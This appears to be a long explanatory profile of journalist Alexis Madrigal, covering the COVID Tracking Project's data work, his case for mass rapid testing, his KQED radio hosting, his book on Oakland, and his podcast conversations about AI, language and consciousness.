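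The CDC's admission is the strongest evidence in the article. As recently as 18 May the CDC had said on its website that the figures covered only viral tests, and it then removed the sentence. Madrigal and Meyer also pointed out that on the day of the change the CDC added 630,205 tests but only 52,429 positive results, which lowered its overall positivity from 15 to 14 per cent. This is weaker evidence, because a batch of purely viral tests could have lowered the average in the same way. The new batch had a positivity of 8.3 per cent, and recent positivity in the states' own figures had already dropped to 6 per cent.

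Nobody outside the CDC knew how many antibody tests were in its total, though a spokeswoman told NPR that most of the data came from viral tests. The COVID Tracking Project had the same problem because it relied on state figures, and Pennsylvania, Texas and Georgia were also combining the two kinds of test. Its count of daily tests had risen from about 147,000 to more than 413,000 in a month, and Madrigal and Meyer acknowledged that some of the increase might be illusory. Reporting by the Richmond Times-Dispatch and The Atlantic led Virginia to separate its results, and the state's governor apologised.

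### What the data showed

Madrigal described that summer's trends in a public radio interview, Fresh Air's *'Radical' COVID Testing Plan Could Offer A 'Return To Normal,' Journalist Says*. North-eastern states had kept testing more people as their outbreaks eased, and he thought this helped them contain the virus. Southern states were testing fewer people as cases fell, which he considered the most troubling trend in the data. Black, Latino and Native American people were catching the virus at higher rates than others, and in many cases were also dying at higher rates and younger.

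By December the project could also show how long people's behavior took to affect the numbers. In PBS's *COVID Tracking Project Founder* (2020), Madrigal estimated that a test confirms an infection about five days after it happens, hospital admissions rise 10 to 12 days after that, and deaths appear about three weeks after the confirmed cases. More than 100,000 people were in hospital with COVID-19 that month, and he warned that because of these delays the next few weeks would be worse no matter what people did now. Infections from Thanksgiving gatherings, he said, had barely begun to show.

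The team trusted the hospital figures most. In July 2020 the Trump administration ordered hospitals to report to the Department of Health and Human Services instead of the CDC. The change caused confusion at first, but it filled gaps, and the federal numbers came to match the project's closely. This match is the best published check on the project's accuracy, but both sets of numbers came from the same hospitals, so a mistake made there could appear in both.

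Testing data never reached that standard. Some laboratories still sent results by fax, and many of those results were never included in state counts. Schools and nursing homes began using rapid antigen tests, which detect a viral protein, and states often lost track of them. The CDC and the states continued to publish different totals. But the CDC acknowledged in June 2020 that the project's data on race and ethnicity might be more complete than its own.

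The team removed figures that it could not defend. In November 2020 it dropped the national total of people ever admitted to hospital, because 20 states had never reported one. In January 2021 it removed the states' counts of "recovered" patients, because no two states defined recovery the same way and some included people with lasting illness. The project recorded cases and deaths on the day a state announced them, so the numbers dipped at weekends and jumped when a laboratory cleared a backlog. It therefore advised people to use 7- or 14-day averages.

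From the first weeks, newsrooms including The New York Times, Vox and Politico depended on the data. The COVID Tracking Project's *Our Analysis* lists the Trump and Biden administrations, the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as users, and counts more than 1,000 academic papers and 7,700 news stories that cited it. Members of Congress used it in at least 11 letters demanding answers about the pandemic response. Madrigal told Fresh Air that it sometimes felt "ludicrous" for volunteers and people on stipends to be doing this job.

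### The case for mass rapid testing

In August 2020, Madrigal and Meyer also argued in The Atlantic for a different kind of testing. "The Plan That Could Give Us Our Lives Back" drew on the ideas of Michael Mina, a Harvard epidemiologist. Mina wanted the government to make enormous numbers of cheap paper-strip tests so that people could test their own saliva at home, every day if necessary.

Madrigal explained the reasoning on Fresh Air. Many people spread the virus before they have symptoms or without ever having any. The standard PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material, was very accurate but cost $100 or more and took days. By the time the result arrived, the person might have infected others or stopped being contagious. A test strip costing a dollar or two could give a result in about 15 minutes, before someone left for work or school.

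The obvious objection to strip tests was that they miss more infections than PCR. Madrigal accepted that some people would get a negative result, visit someone they loved and infect them. He replied that this was already happening, because the existing system was missing a large share of infections, and that frequent testing would make up for some of the errors. If a test missed 30 per cent of contagious people and each day's errors were independent, testing on two consecutive days would miss 9 per cent and testing on three would miss less than 3 per cent. The real gain would be smaller, because a person who takes a poor sample one day may well do so the next.

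Madrigal had weaker answers to the other objections. The plan depended on people testing themselves daily and staying at home after a positive result, and he admitted that they might not. Manufacturers might not make enough strips. Home tests would also deprive health departments of results, because people would have to report their own. He thought losing this data would be worth it only if the plan stopped the pandemic.

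The United States never tried the plan nationally. The plan called for tens of millions of strips a day, while estimates at the time put the supply of rapid tests that needed a small machine at perhaps 4 million a week by the end of October. Just after Madrigal recorded the interview, the FDA authorised a $5 rapid test from Abbott Laboratories, but a health worker had to administer it. Vaccines arrived that winter, before anyone could learn whether daily home testing would have ended the pandemic without them. The loss of data did happen. By March 2021 tens of millions of antigen tests seemed to be missing from the national figures, and as home tests became common, official counts increasingly understated how many people were testing positive.

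### Why the count stopped

The founders had expected to work for a couple of weeks at most, until the federal government took over, according to Campus Technology's *Johns Hopkins Now Compiling U.S. COVID Testing Data* (2021). In December 2020 Madrigal told PBS that the new federal hospital data were "pretty solid". CJR reported that by early 2021 he and Kissane were confident that federal officials were reproducing most of the project's core data, and they trusted the Biden administration not to withdraw the data suddenly. The work had also taken tens of thousands of hours.

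Daily collection ended on 7 March 2021, exactly a year after it began and three months before Madrigal moved to KQED. By that date CDC (2021) figures showed 343 million PCR tests. Johns Hopkins University took over compiling state testing data. A smaller team wrote reports on the project's methods until the summer, and The Atlantic later donated the records to UCSF.

Madrigal and Kissane did not think the government had solved the problem. They wrote that the data remained "persistently messy" and that the pandemic response had assumed a precision that did not exist. Madrigal and Meyer developed this point in a closing essay for The Atlantic, where they wrote that "data are how our leaders apprehend reality." They argued that officials had spent years planning for a pandemic, but their plans took good data for granted and made no allowance for failures as data moved from local offices to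 the states and from the states to Washington.

In August 2020, Madrigal told Fresh Air that the system had collapsed because it lacked one crucial fact, the number of people who were sick. That explanation seems too simple, because the hospital data were good by December and the country was still recording 3,000 deaths in a single day. At the time, Madrigal put much of the blame on misinformation and on the government's failure to pay people to stay at home.

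His remedy was a law that would set national standards for reporting health data and provide the money to meet them. The project's experience suggests that the money matters at least as much as the standards. Cases were among the few figures that the federal government clearly defined, and The Atlantic article by Schechtman and Simon describes how differently the states applied that definition. The CDC also took just over a year to connect every state to its electronic system for test results. Schechtman and Simon also asked for a cheaper change, that officials openly state the limitations of such data whenever they present it.

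## What has he done since 2021, and what does he say about AI?

Madrigal joined KQED in 2021 and took over the 9 a.m. hour of *Forum* from Michael Krasny, who had retired that February after 28 years at the station. KQED put the audience at about 246,000 radio listeners a week, plus 70,000 people who listened online or downloaded the podcast. Madrigal's hour concentrates on the Bay Area, while public stations across California carry Mina Kim's hour.

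A 2025 version of his KQED author page, *Alexis Madrigal*, lists episodes on subjects as varied as brainwashing, picture books, venture capital, the musician Sly Stone and President Trump's address to Congress. Madrigal already had practice at live interviews, having moderated public conversations for City Arts & Lectures since 2015 with guests such as Ta-Nehisi Coates and Stacey Abrams.

*Forum*'s format leaves him little room for his own opinions. At The Atlantic he could spend thousands of words on one set of figures. On *Forum* he shares the hour with guests and with listeners, who can take part by phone, email, social media or Discord, according to the programme's page, KQED's *Forum*. He mostly asks questions, which are poor evidence of what he believes because a host may ask what a listener would ask, or ask something to draw the guest out. His opening statements are better evidence,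 but they are short. His introduction to an hour on AI in February 2026 was about 270 words long.

### *The Pacific Circuit*

While at KQED, Madrigal finished his second book, *The Pacific Circuit*, which came out in March 2025. On his website, he describes it as the story of how "a logistical revolution that began in Oakland has transformed urban America", based on nearly a decade of reporting on the city, the technology industry and the global economy. KQED had described the book differently when he joined, as one about the Bay Area's mix of radical politics, technological innovation and racial identity. *Containers* had already connected these subjects in its coverage of West Oakland, where residents organised against pollution from the port.

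The claim that the revolution began in Oakland needs some qualification, because modern container shipping is usually dated to a 1956 voyage from Newark, New Jersey. Oakland is more plausibly the starting point of the trans-Pacific trade that grew out of the Vietnam War, which Madrigal had described in *Containers*.

He has also put some of his source material on his website. The archive, *How the Bay Was Built*, collects maps, planning documents and other primary sources on the region's physical and social infrastructure.

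### AI on *Forum*

Madrigal gave his view of AI on 26 February 2026, at the start of KQED's *AI is Changing Fast. How Are You Using It Now?* (2026). He began by saying that many listeners distrusted AI companies' motives, worried about the environment and felt that the biggest technology companies were forcing these tools on people who did not want them. He sympathised with many of these concerns and said he had covered technology for too long to imagine that AI would be "harmless, utopian, or even necessarily a net good". But he also thought that many people outside the field had an outdated idea of what the tools could do.

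His rule of thumb was that AI tools were "bad to very bad at human things", by which he meant making art, writing interesting prose and surprising people with insight. They were "astounding" at what he called computer things, such as summarising a huge dataset, finding the outliers in it or writing a small program to connect two internet services. He added that they were not oracles and worked this well when people gave them reliable documents and data.

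Madrigal's evidence for the computer half of the rule came from his own use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He helps run a membership programme and used to number each new member by hand in a spreadsheet. He asked Claude for code that would check for new members and update the sheet. Claude wrote it and walked him through running it on a cloud service. He had automated about half a dozen household processes this way, and said it had fundamentally changed how he thought about the tools. The example is small, but the result is easy to check because a membership number is either in the sheet or missing. He gave no comparable example for art or prose.

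He also compared the new tools with Yahoo Pipes, an earlier service for connecting websites and data feeds. He said Pipes "never quite worked", and that AI now seemed to be delivering what Pipes had promised. *Powering the Dream* similarly describes many good ideas that failed and returned decades later in another form.

The guests were three technology journalists, Nitasha Tiku, Heather Kelly and Maxwell Zeff. Madrigal asked Zeff why most large companies in a survey had reported that AI did not raise productivity, yet a few months later AI companies were saying that Claude wrote the code for its own next version. Zeff answered with the example of adding a menu to a website. An AI agent, a program that can use other software to carry out a task, reads the site's code, works out where the menu belongs and builds it. The engineer spends a minute typing the request and then reviews the result,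 for a job that might once have taken an hour or two. Zeff thought people in journalism, finance, law and medicine had not yet been through the same change, which explains how programmers could gain while most companies saw no improvement. But his account came from people at technology companies and AI laboratories, who have reasons to be enthusiastic.

Madrigal then asked Kelly whether she was saving time or "just creating different work". She thought she was saving time, though she still had to check the results and tended to fill the spare hours with new projects. He also asked how people could tell which friction in their lives was necessary and which they should remove. Tiku did not really answer, and talked instead about the busywork that companies create by keeping their apps and data incompatible, which hardly anyone would defend. The harder cases are tasks such as writing an essay,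 where the effort may be the point. Kelly had mentioned earlier that people were using chatbots for those as well.

Madrigal has also interviewed guests on *Forum* about their books on AI. In 2025 he hosted Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who argues in *Superagency* that AI will give people more power over their lives. On 6 October 2026 his guest was Kevin Roose, who had worked with him at Fusion and had just published *The AGI Chronicles*, on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). KQED's announcement, *Tech Writer Kevin Roose on the Trillion-Dollar Sprint* (2026), distinguishes AI that can find a recipe or summarise a contract from AGI that can write the recipe, draft the contract and drive a car. This is a poor distinction, because chatbots were already writing recipes and contracts. Researchers more often use "AGI" for a system that can match people across the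 whole range of intellectual work.

Kim, not Madrigal, hosted the programme's hour on the dangers of AI that September. According to KQED's *How to Parse Escalating Warnings About AI*, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were among the technology leaders calling for slower development. An Anthropic researcher had resigned over AI's threat to human existence, and nearly 1,400 AI workers had signed an open letter asking for government oversight.

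Madrigal's own remarks on risk are much more general. He doubts that AI will be harmless, and in February he left open whether the boom would end in a burst bubble or a breakthrough. He did not say in that opening statement or in the first episode of his podcast on AI how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, whether researchers can make advanced systems reliably do what people intend, or which laws he would support. His silence on these questions does not indicate a position either way.

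### *Dream Machines*

The podcast, *Dream Machines*, began in August 2026. Madrigal hosts it with his friend Robin Sloan, who wrote *Mr. Penumbra's 24-Hour Bookstore* and experimented early with language models in fiction. In *Dream Machines revs up*, Sloan (2026) described their method as moving their text messages into a studio. He was proud that KQED produced the series, because that made it "public conversation, not industry capture". On the series page, *Dream Machines*, KQED names two sets of private donors and the station's members as funders, and promises a series that avoids both "sensationalism" and "doom and gloom".

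| Guest | Who they are | Subject | In the radio special |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annalee Newitz | Journalist and novelist | San Francisco's booms, language and robot minds | Yes |
| Erik Brynjolfsson | Economist at Stanford | Who benefits from the wealth AI creates | Yes |
| Jungwon Byun | Co-founder of Elicit, an AI company in Oakland | AI in scientific research | No |
| Camilo Landau | Musician and music analyst | AI-generated music | Yes |

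On 2 November the station published KQED's *Dream Machines Radio Special*, an hour of excerpts from three of the four conversations.

The Byun episode is a fair test of the promise to avoid industry hype, because she runs an AI company. In KQED's *What Happens When AI Does The Science?* (2026), she explained that Elicit answers researchers' questions and links each claim to a published study. A research director at a large drug company had used it to map about 16,000 cancer drugs and look for openings. She was also frank about a weakness of language models in general. They used to cite papers that did not exist, which anyone could catch with a quick search. Now they may cite a real paper for a claim it does not contain, which a reader can catch only by reading the whole paper.

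The hosts asked Byun about the promise that AI will cure cancer, which AI companies use to justify data centres and lost jobs. Byun expected AI to shorten much of the work before and after clinical trials, but it could not shorten the trials that measure how long patients survive, which may take ten years. One of the hosts replied that the industry was selling something larger, science that AI agents carry out and improve more or less by themselves. Byun believed that would happen too and called it "just a matter of time". She had no comparable answer on jobs, and said she worried about what would happen if the economy became highly automated and concentrated in a few hands.

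Byun also disagreed with one part of Madrigal's rule of thumb from February, his claim that insight is among the human things AI does badly. She suspects that insight is "just really powerful search", a series of leaps between distant facts that people make without noticing how, and that a machine could make them too if someone mapped the connections. One of the hosts said that AI's greatest advances so far had been in mathematics and code. Code fits Madrigal's category of computer things, but mathematics fits it badly because finding a proof usually takes insight as well as calculation.

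### Why this boom interests him

In the first episode, KQED's *Language, Landscapes and Robot Minds with Annalee Newitz*, Madrigal said he found the AI boom "a little more thrilling" than San Francisco's last two. He remembered the boom in "Uber for everything" companies as sad because it depended on exploiting workers. He called social media one of the great "oxbow lakes" of technological history, after the bends a river cuts off and leaves behind. He thinks most people have already moved on from the kind of social network Mark Zuckerberg built. He must mean the habit of following friends' posts, since Zuckerberg's apps still have billions of users.

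Madrigal sees AI as different because its results were hard to foresee. Anyone could imagine what would happen if a city let people drive passengers without a taxi licence, but he thought hardly anyone had expected a machine to write and converse this well without a conscious mind.

Newitz considered the AI boom typical of San Francisco in that investors were again pouring enormous sums into something they did not understand. Newitz would have liked some of the money to go to public transport or a better electricity grid. But Newitz found the politics much darker than in the dot-com years around 2000, which had been wasteful but cheerful. According to Newitz, some of the people behind the AI boom favour authoritarian government and would even welcome a return to monarchy.

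Madrigal partly agreed. He pointed to surveys in which people in the 1990s mostly thought the world was improving, while in 2026 people across the political spectrum do not. So "thrilling" describes his curiosity, and he did not claim the boom was good for the city.

### Language without a mind

Madrigal said that language models were "driving stakes" through ideas he may once have cherished, including the idea that only something conscious could use language this well. "It just turns out actually that does work," he said.

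Madrigal concluded that fluency does not require consciousness because he assumed, without defending it, that language models are not conscious. Someone surer of the old belief that fluency requires consciousness could instead conclude that the models are conscious. Choosing between these conclusions requires evidence about consciousness other than how well the models talk.

Newitz, whose novel *Automatic Noodle* follows four robots who open a restaurant in San Francisco, was more cautious. Newitz admitted to seeing personhood in almost everything, including the studio microphone, though less so in ChatGPT, and was not convinced that today's models are people. But Newitz thought the possibility deserved serious attention because, if the models were people, the companies would be building and selling people, which Newitz called slavery.

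Newitz also suggested that writers may overrate language. Perhaps models learn it easily because it is "no big deal", and something else makes humans special. Newitz drew this argument from archaeology, where societies that left writing can be harder to understand than those that left none, because scholars give the texts too much weight. Kings paid for inscriptions about themselves, and powerful Roman men wrote nasty things about freed slaves and sex workers, whose own accounts are missing.

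These examples show that writing is a biased record of a society, but not that it is an easy skill, because a text that misleads historians can still have required a mind to produce. If Newitz is right about language, though, Madrigal's surprise is easier to explain. He had treated fluent speech as a sign of consciousness because, until recently, only conscious beings produced it.

### How well anyone understands the models

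Madrigal was also drawn to the "mystery" at the centre of the technology, which "even the people working on it don't totally get". Sloan said language models were as much organic as engineered. Madrigal agreed that they resemble an organism, in which it is hard to see how parts at different scales produce the behaviour of the whole.

Newitz was unimpressed and compared language models to Microsoft Windows, which thousands of engineers worked on and no single person fully understands. The same is true of a big video game. Newitz is right that people often build things too large for one person to understand, but language models are hard to understand for a different reason. People wrote every part of Windows, so an engineer can read the code for any part and often find a colleague who remembers why it is there. Nobody wrote the rules a language model uses to pick its next word. Training adjusts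 billions of numbers until the output improves, and researchers then have to work out what those numbers do. Madrigal's comparison with an organism describes this better.

Newitz and Sloan had the sharpest disagreement of the episode. Newitz objected to the idea that AI has no body, arguing that its body is the data centre, usually in a poorer region that suffers the environmental harm while the user talks to something that seems to come from nowhere. Sloan replied that where the machines are matters a great deal to people, but that the landscape a language model moves through is language. Madrigal did not take a side. He described what users meet as "a bright, friendly, chirpy presence".

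### Asking the machine what a human is

Madrigal also criticized the people who build AI systems, many of whom, he said, more or less believe that humans are bad at figuring things out. Their solution is to feed a machine every word and video people have ever published and let it find the pattern of what a human is. San Francisco is now full of people who think this way, and he was not sure what that would do to the city.

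Sloan connected this attitude with the "bitter lesson", an argument in AI research that general methods with more computing power and data eventually outperform methods built on human expertise. Newitz called the attitude nihilistic and saw it as a way of avoiding democracy, because it means asking a machine what people want instead of asking them. Newitz wanted some of the AI money to go to the humanities and social sciences, so that people who study human beings would help develop the models. The bitter lesson is a claim about which methods make software work, so a programmer can accept it and still believe in democracy. Newitz's objection applies to those who also expect software to decide what a society should do.

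### Meeting in person

Near the end of the conversation, Newitz predicted a backlash against an internet full of AI-generated "slop". Newitz expected people to look for things that a human had clearly made, such as a scribbled, cut-up home-made magazine, and to gather more in bars, libraries and schools. Madrigal agreed that the physical world now had a "bonus", but pointed out that a printed magazine could still contain text written by AI. He put more trust in meeting face to face, where people know they are not dealing with a machine.

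Newitz had named one of Madrigal's projects, Local Economy, as a model for this future. Madrigal runs it as a member-supported storefront in Oakland's Rockridge neighbourhood, where neighbours meet for workshops and other events. He therefore has a stake in the prediction, and he offered no figures to show that people are going out more. His narrower point, that being in the same room has become a way to be sure of talking to a human, does not depend on such figures.
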